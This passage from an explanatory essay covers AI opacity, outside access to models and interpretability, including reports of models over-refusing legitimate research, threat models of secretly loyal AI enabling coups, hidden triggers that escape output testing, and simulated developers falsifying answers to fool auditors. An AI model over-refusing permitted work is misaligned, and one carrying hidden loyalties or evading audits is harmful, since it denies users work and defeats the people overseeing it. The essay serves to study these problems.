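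The experiment is also the best argument against blaming closed internals for hidden bias. Finke and Casper found the bias using only outputs, which anyone can obtain, but they couldn't establish why it was there. The companies might have trained it in deliberately or caused it by accident, or it might have emerged in training as a goal that nobody chose. Training records would probably be more useful than activations for determining which of these happened. Sometimes the explanation is simpler. Finke and Casper cite an admission by xAI's head of engineering that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) had contained an instruction aimed at sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Anyone who could read the prompt would have found that instruction without interpretability research.

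Testing a model's outputs is a good way to find a small bias that affects many answers, but a poor way to find a loyalty that rarely shows. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 random requests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten thousand testers who send a thousand requests each would expect to see the misbehaviour about ten times, though one of them would have to recognise it. If the trigger is a secret phrase that nobody would type by accident, extra testers do not help. Examining the model's internals might help, although nobody can yet promise that it would find such a loyalty.

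Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) is about who could create such loyalties. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first company that trains one to keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up the company's own research. In April 2025, he guessed that the gap between a new capability's first appearance and its announcement was already three to nine months.

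Kokotajlo argues that during those months, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and choose which warnings to take seriously. That group would also decide whom the system should side with if the company and the government disagreed, and whether it should ever report its makers for wrongdoing. Members of the group could train the system to help them seize power. Or they might start with something smaller, such as asking it how to avoid a trial over reckless decisions they had already made.

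Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI systems might replace them, and if those systems were secretly loyal to one person, far fewer people would be left to refuse.

A secret AGI project might leak. Google tried to keep quiet about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a military project to analyse drone footage, but the press learned of both in 2018. Kokotajlo argues that an AGI project would be easier to keep secret because AI would do much of the research, so fewer people would need to be involved. He also expects company leaders to bring in the President early, which would incline the White House to treat an employee who later spoke out as a traitor rather than a whistleblower.

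All of this is a forecast, and Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in it. The small biases have been measured in four companies' models, while the coup has a plausible mechanism but no example. The biases don't prove that a coup is coming, but both depend on users being unable to find out what someone trained a model to do.

### Outsiders who fall behind

People outside AI companies may also end up with worse tools than people inside them. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the model access gap. The gap is between employees of the leading AI companies and the safety researchers, auditors, grantmakers and others outside them whose work might help AI development go well. If AI does more of everyone's research, the people with the newest model will get more done, and the people trying to check on them will fall behind.

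The post's guess is that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. How much that matters depends on how the pace of progress changes. If the speed-up from the best model doubles every three months, an outsider who is three months behind always works at half an insider's speed. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same lag leaves the outsider working at a smaller fraction of the insider's speed each year. If progress slows, the outsider catches up.

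The post illustrates the accelerating case with speed-ups from a forecasting model by AI Futures. A speed-up is how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it. The last column is the insiders' speed-up divided by the outsiders'.

| Date | Newest model | Three months behind | Six months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
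| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 190 times |

These figures are guesses about models that don't exist. The author put question marks after the outsiders' figures for June 2028, and expects the whole table to overstate the gap because AI speeds up many outsiders' work less than it speeds up software work. The general argument is more useful than the numbers. If progress accelerates, a delay that seems trivial now could leave outsiders very far behind, even if it stays the same length.

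*Model access for third-parties* considers several causes besides late release. Companies might never release their best models, which the author ranks as the most serious possibility. They might also add safeguards that block legitimate research, charge more than outsiders can pay, or keep fine-tuning to themselves. According to the post, the most powerful internal models were not for sale to the public in late June 2026. The author gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the generation about to be released would be the last that almost anyone could buy.

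One commenter was very surprised by that, since AI companies need revenue and better models bring it in. The author replied that companies could keep growing by selling existing models to more customers, or raise money by showing investors the new ones in private. Both are possible, but a company that held back its new models would lose sales to any rival that didn't. That is a fairly strong reason to expect delays more than permanent secrecy.

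The author had thought safeguards weren't getting in researchers' way, but several commenters corrected this. One said cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for a team working on AI control. Another, who does strategy research, had been blocked by Anthropic's Fable model while reviewing documents. A third had put about two million tokens of interpretability work through the same model with no trouble. These are conflicting anecdotes, but they show that two people can pay for the same model and get different amounts of research out of it.

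A supportive reply to the post separates using AI from studying it. People who use a model want it to do work, such as writing code or checking an argument, and mainly need the newest version at an affordable price. Studying a model means finding out what it is like, which requires access to its internals, fine-tuning, and the ability to write the start of its answer and see how it continues. The commenter considers use and study about equally important, but *Model access for third-parties* is mostly about use.

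When a company promises outsiders "access to our best models", it could mean that they can use the models or that they can inspect them. A company could sell its newest model to everyone on the day it was finished, leaving no gap in use, but nobody outside could inspect it for a hidden loyalty. It could also open last year's model to full inspection while keeping this year's to itself. Researchers would then learn a good deal about last year's model but fall behind in everything else. Kokotajlo would like at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored API access to every model a company uses internally. That would close much of the gap in use, but it would add less to what researchers could study unless the API exposed internals.

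The same commenter also warns that a company might restrict its best model to a small group of its own staff, so a safety researcher who takes a job there to get access could lose that access when the work matters most.

Outsiders who get special access depend on the company's goodwill, which gives the company another kind of power. Commenters argued about whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, should say publicly what access it has. One thought silence was reasonable, because otherwise other organisations would pester the companies for the same treatment and the companies might become less generous. Another couldn't understand why safety organisations would make the companies' arguments for them. A METR staff member said that METR usually describes its access when it publishes an evaluation. But evaluators who worry that they could lose their access by complaining will probably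 complain less than they should.

### Does openness spread power?

If opacity concentrates power, openness would only partly spread it. Sharing knowledge doesn't diminish it, but power over other people is relative. When a company and a student both learn a better way to steer models, the company can apply it to a product with millions of users, while the student can apply it only to whatever runs on her laptop. She may be no closer to matching the company's power than before. She does gain the ability to notice what the company is doing and object, but this matters only if someone with authority over the company listens.

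Access programmes can also favour people who already have money and connections. *Model access for third-parties* expects outsiders to be able to spend billions of dollars on AI labour, mostly from philanthropy, and explicitly excludes the general public from its proposal. Equal access for well-funded safety organisations would make companies easier to check, but it would also create a new gap between those organisations and everyone else. The paper suggests judging whether a model is widely available by whether PauseAI UK could use it. This is a good test because PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, so a company that chose which outsiders got access would be unlikely to pick it first.

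Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model is neutral. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and its models favoured DeepSeek in Finke and Casper's experiment. Google keeps its Gemini models closed, and the experiment found no evidence that Google's models favoured Google. The experiment covered only seven companies, which is too few to establish how openness relates to bias. Open weights let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, but they also let anyone train a loyalty of their own into a model and distribute the altered copy.

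Some people would prefer less openness towards the public. One commenter on the LessWrong post welcomed the closing of public access as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organisations should keep theirs. Kokotajlo used to hold a related view, that openness would intensify the race between developers and that the best protection was for responsible people to win it. He now thinks that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, that China will learn the important facts by spying, and that even responsible people would be tempted to abuse so much power. The point about spying is less convincing for American companies, which presumably spy on each other less effectively than governments do, so a domestic rival could still learn from a published milestone what was possible.

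His compromise is for the company to keep the weights private, but tell the public what its newest systems can do and let scientists study them and criticise its case that they are safe. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. The group would get better advice, but the public's knowledge may matter more, since it is harder to abuse a system when thousands of people know what it can do.

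If only governments had access, they would know things that voters don't about systems they might want to use on those voters. *Model access for third-parties* is "a little worried" about governments having much better access than the public. Governments do have advantages as a check on the companies, because they can demand answers that researchers can only request, and voters can remove them. How good a check they are also depends on which part of the government has access. A legislature or an independent regulator can oppose both a company and a president, while a few officials who report to the president may have the same reasons for secrecy as the company. Kokotajlo's precedent is the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. Stalin ended up better informed about the American bomb than Congress was.

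## How far current methods make a large model readable

Many arguments for letting outsiders look inside a model assume that they could then work out what it is doing. With today's methods, they sometimes can. Anyone who has the weights can record every number the model computes, but most of the difficulty is in knowing how to interpret those numbers. Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, calls the whole process "fully observable if we just knew how to look".

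Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, had helped persuade the field that neural networks are tangled. In October 2026, Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly aren't, and gave a new explanation of why they had seemed tangled.

### More concepts than neurons

The obvious way to read a model is to study one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit inside a layer, and its activation is a single number. If each neuron responded to only one thing, such as Spanish or food, researchers could label them all and use the labels to interpret the model's activity.

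Early attempts to interpret individual neurons went badly. InceptionV1, an image model, had a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings polysemantic. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

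The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C. On a graph with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, each feature is an arrow of length 1, 120 degrees from the other two. A points to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adds the results.

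| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the network can ignore the negative readings and get exactly the right answer. When A and B are both active, each reads 0.5, the same as if each were active at half strength by some other route. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the readings are the same as when none is active.

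The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 1 per cent of the moments when any is active, compared with 57 per cent if each is active half the time. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text (few sentences mention both beef and the Titanic), so a network could fit in many more features with little interference between them.

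More features also create a risk of detecting one that isn't there. In Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons represent five concepts, and activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the concepts are arrows spaced 72 degrees apart, two that aren't neighbours add up to an arrow pointing at the concept between them. The sum scores 0.62 on that concept but only 0.19 on each of the two active ones.

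Superposition would explain why individual neurons look confusing. In the example with three features, the first neuron's value is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it responds to all three. But neurons can also be confusing without superposition. If two neurons represent just two features, whose arrows are perpendicular but point diagonally, each neuron responds to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. The remedy in both cases is to look for directions instead of neurons, but nobody knows the directions in advance.

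### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to find those directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a single-layer language model.

Researchers first run a great deal of text through the model and save the activations from one place inside it. Each saved activation is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₘ, and sets any negative strengths to zero. The second half, the decoder, has a direction d for each feature and a fixed offset b, and tries to rebuild the original activation:

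x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error measures how inaccurate the reconstruction is. The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. After training, a person or another model reads the passages where each feature is strongest and names the feature. Steering with the feature can then show whether it affects the model's behavior.

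The penalty itself can make the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is active. Suppose the autoencoder has found A's direction exactly, and A is active at strength 1. Its estimate f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, so f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1.

An autoencoder can also learn combined features that the model doesn't have. When A and B are active together, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An autoencoder with separate features for A and B needs two strengths of 1 to rebuild this sum, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If a spare feature points in the direction of the sum, the penalty is only λ. So a model that represents "Spanish" and "food" separately might appear to have a single feature for Spanish food, because that gave the autoencoder a lower penalty.

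The error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. Even a small error can contain something important. If the features capture 95 per cent of the variation in the marking model's activations, whatever made it reject "carne" could still be in the other 5 per cent, because a pattern that matters for one question in ten thousand barely affects the average.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found evidence that sparse autoencoders lose some of the information in a model's activations. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that hadn't appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's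 reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmfulness. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Simple methods have also done well at steering language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at this task. The result is familiar enough to appear in a rap verse insulting sparse autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone* annotates the verse line by line.

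But these contests favour the simple methods, because the researchers already know what they are looking for. A probe for harmful requests needs examples of such requests, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and so might find something nobody thought to test for. This is much of its appeal to people worried about hidden behaviour. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new variant, though it says its results should be treated like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

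Even a well-chosen feature can be hard to interpret. Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features that seemed relevant to safety, but described the work as very preliminary in its write-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A feature that responds to lies, for example, might be active because the model is lying or because it is reading about lies in a detective story.

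### Tracing one answer

A list of features gives some idea of what is active inside a model, but not of how one feature influences another. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to try to trace the steps behind a particular answer.

The original model's neurons are hard to follow, so researchers build a replacement model. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, using a small number of features. These features replace the neurons. Because the replacement model is imperfect, researchers add error terms for the prompt they are studying, so that its activations and final answer match the original's exactly. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much information each token takes from the others.

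With all this fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If "Spanish" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "translation" has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Researchers calculate these contributions throughout the model, discard the small ones and draw the rest as a graph leading from the prompt to the answer. They then change some of the features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

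The method has worked well on some prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through a group of features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

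"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask, so the figure is only a rough guide. Even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which for some prompts is the interesting part.

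An attribution graph for the Spanish test might be one of the unsatisfying ones. The marking model gave No a score of 3 and Yes a score of 2, a difference of 1 in favour of No. Suppose a feature for "correct translation" contributes −0.9 to that difference, a feature for "trick question" contributes 0.7, and the error terms contribute 1.2, which adds up to 1. The two named features total −0.2, so on their own they would have produced a Yes. The candidate lost her mark because of something in the unnamed error terms.

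Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. If the exam board had a thousand disputed marks and each took three hours, it would spend 3,000 hours and, at the same success rate, get about 250 satisfying answers. Software agents now do some of this work, which should reduce the hours people spend on it but won't necessarily make the other 750 graphs any clearer.

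### More than one explanation can fit

Researchers can also understand every part of a network and still not know which explanation is right. For example, a tiny network might have two switches as inputs, each 0 or 1. One neuron adds the inputs. Another subtracts 1 from that total and turns any negative result into 0. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second, so it is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise.

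Someone might explain this network as logic, in which one neuron detects that at least one switch is on, the other detects that both are, and the output indicates whether exactly one is on. Someone else might explain it as binary addition, in which the neurons compute the total and the digit to carry, and the output is the remaining digit. Both accounts fit every possible input and every activation, so more access would not help choose between them.

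In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem systematically. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and applied the usual tests to each. In some cases, several parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour. A single part could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the whole network. These were toy networks. A large model might have fewer explanations that are both simple and accurate, but nobody can list all the candidates to check.

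Something similar has happened with real models, though for less fundamental reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams mapping the features of the same AI reported different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to apparently unrelated text. This is a commentator's summary and doesn't measure how often the maps disagreed.

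Two explanations can coexist harmlessly if they predict the same behaviour. An engineer who wants the network with two switches to keep working doesn't care whether it is doing logic or arithmetic. When two explanations predict different behaviour, more tests can sometimes decide between them, which is how the cat-and-car neuron got a new explanation.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Cammarata had thought for years that this neuron mixed cats and cars. When he asked what the images had in common, he decided within seconds that it detected V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, but does respond to foxes' faces and to pool tables, which the label "cats and cars" would not have predicted.

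He now thinks the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He believes most apparently polysemantic neurons result from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and picks up related ones during training. Its meanings then look unrelated to someone who didn't see how they developed. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", even though "i" and "y" are never adjacent in that phrase.

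Cammarata also blames bad design for some of the difficulty in interpreting models. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become common, and now rates 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons as easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but he didn't find them combining unrelated ones. If this holds for language models, companies could make their models easier to interpret by choosing the right architecture.

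Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron, either its positive or its negative activations, and the two sides can do different things. The 90 per cent figure, which attracted the most attention, is therefore not quite the share of neurons with one meaning. If the two sides of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons.

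Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. The percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. He included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against taking it as precise. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the cat-and-car neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape.

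Enthusiasts compared the 90 per cent figure with an older result for GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata had also worked on and which found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The models and the tests are both different. The old project tested whether a short explanation could predict how a neuron's activity varied, whereas the new audit checks whether its activity has one main theme. A better comparison is Cammarata's recent look at GPT-2 XL itself. From a random sample of 500 neurons, he estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four points either way. This is still an easier test than the one behind the 1.7 per cent figure.

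Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was interested but not persuaded. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection is serious because someone looking for a theme can find one in almost anything. For example, the theme "things that a traveller might mention" would cover the Titanic, beef and most of the Spanish vocabulary test.

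A good way to answer this objection is to describe what a neuron means and test whether the description predicts anything. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, does this for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Software agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were badly wrong.

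Accuracy of 95 per cent is less useful for finding rare events. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't, so fewer than one in fifty of its choices would be right. The descriptions clearly contain real information, but one that passes this test may still be much too broad.

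Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in its specialised sub-networks on each run, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired this way. A short description therefore seems to capture most of what a neuron does in ordinary text. But average loss is a poor measure of rare behaviour, and they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

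Support has also come from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the author of a Gospel and about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

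In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out neurons that represent unrelated concepts on different occasions.

When researchers tried to make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So a reader might understand each neuron involved in "carne" and still have to consider dozens of them together to understand the mark.

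Readable neurons are already somewhat useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The autoencoders in Google DeepMind's experiment also did worse than trained classifiers. For steering,neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

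Overall, this evidence strongly suggests that neurons are more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. The evidence that superposition was mostly a mistake is weaker, because it depends on how loosely people define a single meaning. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, so it helps that the model is public and that Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view using a different method.

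### Showing that something isn't there

Finding a mechanism in a model is much easier than showing that the model doesn't contain one. A researcher can establish that the marking model represents Spanish food words by finding one convincing example, but to rule out a hidden preference for the vendor's own students, she would have to account for everything in the model that could produce one. No current method lets her do that for a large model, even when she has all the weights.

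Even a small unexplained part of a model is a problem. In a model with a million neuron poles, Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles that nobody understands. Nothing suggests that dangerous mechanisms collect there, but nobody can rule it out. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, once worried that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

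Nanda's main worry applies even to neurons that people understand. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons would have correct, boring labels that didn't reveal the danger of the combination. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and a plan would presumably need more than two neurons.

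Cammarata would reply that nobody has to check every pair of neurons. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. Most pairs of neurons have little to do with each other, and the weights show how they are connected. He also thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out a vague concept like "deception" from unlabelled neurons. This hope is reasonable, though he calls it highly speculative. Until someone understands a whole large model, a report that researchers looked inside one and found nothing dangerous is evidence only about the parts they examined.

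Meanwhile, models are getting more capable. Goodfire agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". At the time, Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full-time. Better agents could help interpretability catch up by running thousands of tedious experiments on neurons, but they also speed up the development of the models that people are trying to understand.

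### Access to numbers and access to explanations

An exam board that downloaded an open-weight model would have every number behind the "carne" mistake, but not necessarily an explanation of it. Orgad and colleagues observe that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use interpretability methods. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" may be correct without helping a developer fix a bug, and it would help the candidate even less.

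The right kind of access depends on the question. Someone with a specific suspicion, such as that the model treats the vendor's students differently, often needs only activations, labelled examples and a simple probe. Someone who doesn't know what to suspect needs a broader map of the model, and until recently that required a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool. Training one on a large model is expensive. A company could therefore publish its weights, keep its autoencoders and their labels private, and remain much better than anyone else at reading its own model.

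If Cammarata is right that neurons are readable as they are, anyone who gets a model's weights also gets the units of explanation and can start labelling them without first training a second network. Producing the labels would still take a lot of processor time, but one group could publish them for everyone who uses that model. Open weights would become much more informative, and outsiders who can't see inside closed models would be missing more. A neuron's history might matter too. The finished model wouldn't reveal that the "do it yourself" neuron began as "iy". Seeing that change requires checkpoints from training, which most open-weight developers don't release.

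If Nanda is right about how much remains hidden, outsiders need to know what an explanation leaves out. A company that cites interpretability as a reason to trust its model could publish the size of the reconstruction error, the share of prompts for which it couldn't make sense of the graphs, and the number of neurons it couldn't label. None of these figures would help anyone copy the model. With them, the exam board would have known that the named features favoured Yes, and that the company didn't know why the model answered No.

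## What access to internals adds to an outside inspection

Companies resist letting outsiders see a model's internals, so it matters whether an inspector could learn as much from more queries or more computing power. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and their 2024 paper sets out the general case against it.

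### The argument that queries are not enough

An auditor with black-box access can easily miss a fault that few inputs trigger, such as a hidden loyalty, and can't rule it out with any finite number of queries. A company that knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. If the product also filters its inputs and outputs, the auditor can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from the filter.

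An outside inspector with access to a model's internals can use gradients to repeatedly adjust an ordinary prompt so that the model becomes more likely to fail. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. She can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

Casper and colleagues think internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor might worry that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. With queries, she can only collect examples and look for pandering, but with access to activations she can also train a probe to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If no probe can do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's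 politics. But a capable model will usually represent something the user has just told it, so this reassuring result would probably be rare. And if a probe did succeed, that wouldn't show pandering, because a model can represent a user's politics without adjusting its answers to them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box access, which it considers the necessary minimum for an audit. Behavioural tests work on any kind of model. They also show what the system does, whereas an interpretation of its activations might be wrong. The paper accepts that some audits need more access and considers which ones. Neither paper measures how much an auditor gains from each kind of access.

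### Trading access against data and computing power

Sarah Cen, who co-wrote that paper, later co-wrote *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which describes simulated audits that varied those three resources separately. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained a probe, here a small neural network, to do the auditor's job with a fixed amount of each resource, and scored it on cases it hadn't seen. They repeated this 64 times for every combination of resources, with different random choices each time.

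The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next level added the model's logits or log-probabilities, and further levels added the activations of its hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries, and compute meant the number of parameters in the probe, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the term.

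They then drew lines connecting the combinations of access and queries that scored equally well. If an audit with little access and many queries lies on the same line as one with more access and fewer queries, the auditor can swap one resource for the other, and the line shows how many extra queries make up for a given reduction in access.

For two of the three tasks, the score was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, with ties counting as half. If a detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies at 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an auditor still has to choose the score above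 which she calls a reply a lie, and a poor choice can produce many false accusations.

### Fairness gaps and falsified answers

A classifier's fairness gap is the difference in how often it gives two groups a favourable answer. If the marking model passed 70 per cent of candidates from city schools and 60 per cent from rural ones, its gap would be 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps on synthetic data, and had the probe estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 answers.

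Data and compute mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a difference in a model's answers between groups. Suppose a model passes half the candidates in each of two groups, and an auditor estimates the gap by counting passes. Her estimate has a standard error of 0.5 with two candidates from each group and 0.1 with fifty from each. The model's activations on the same candidates might help her explain a gap, but she would learn little from them about candidates she hasn't tested.

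Access to internals mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. To test this case, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and acted as a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input. So that the response would look plausible, the developer chose a similar input that the classifier had put in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

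With predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries the auditor made or how large her probe was. A bare "No" looks the same whichever question the model is answering. On average, adding the logit raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost. With full access, AUROC averaged about 0.69, although this average includes probes trained on only one query per classifier.

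A cruder cheat is easier to catch. In an earlier version of the experiment, the developer took the nearest input in the opposite class and ignored confidence. These inputs tended to be borderline cases with logits close to zero, so the logit alone was enough to detect the cheat almost perfectly.

The experiment leaves out a defence that requires only queries. If the model is already on sale, an auditor could put the same questions to the public product under another name and compare the answers. A determined company could also falsify the activations, though Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake than one answer. The classifiers in both tasks were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The reason predictions alone failed should apply to larger models, but the exact scores probably won't.

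### Lies by language models

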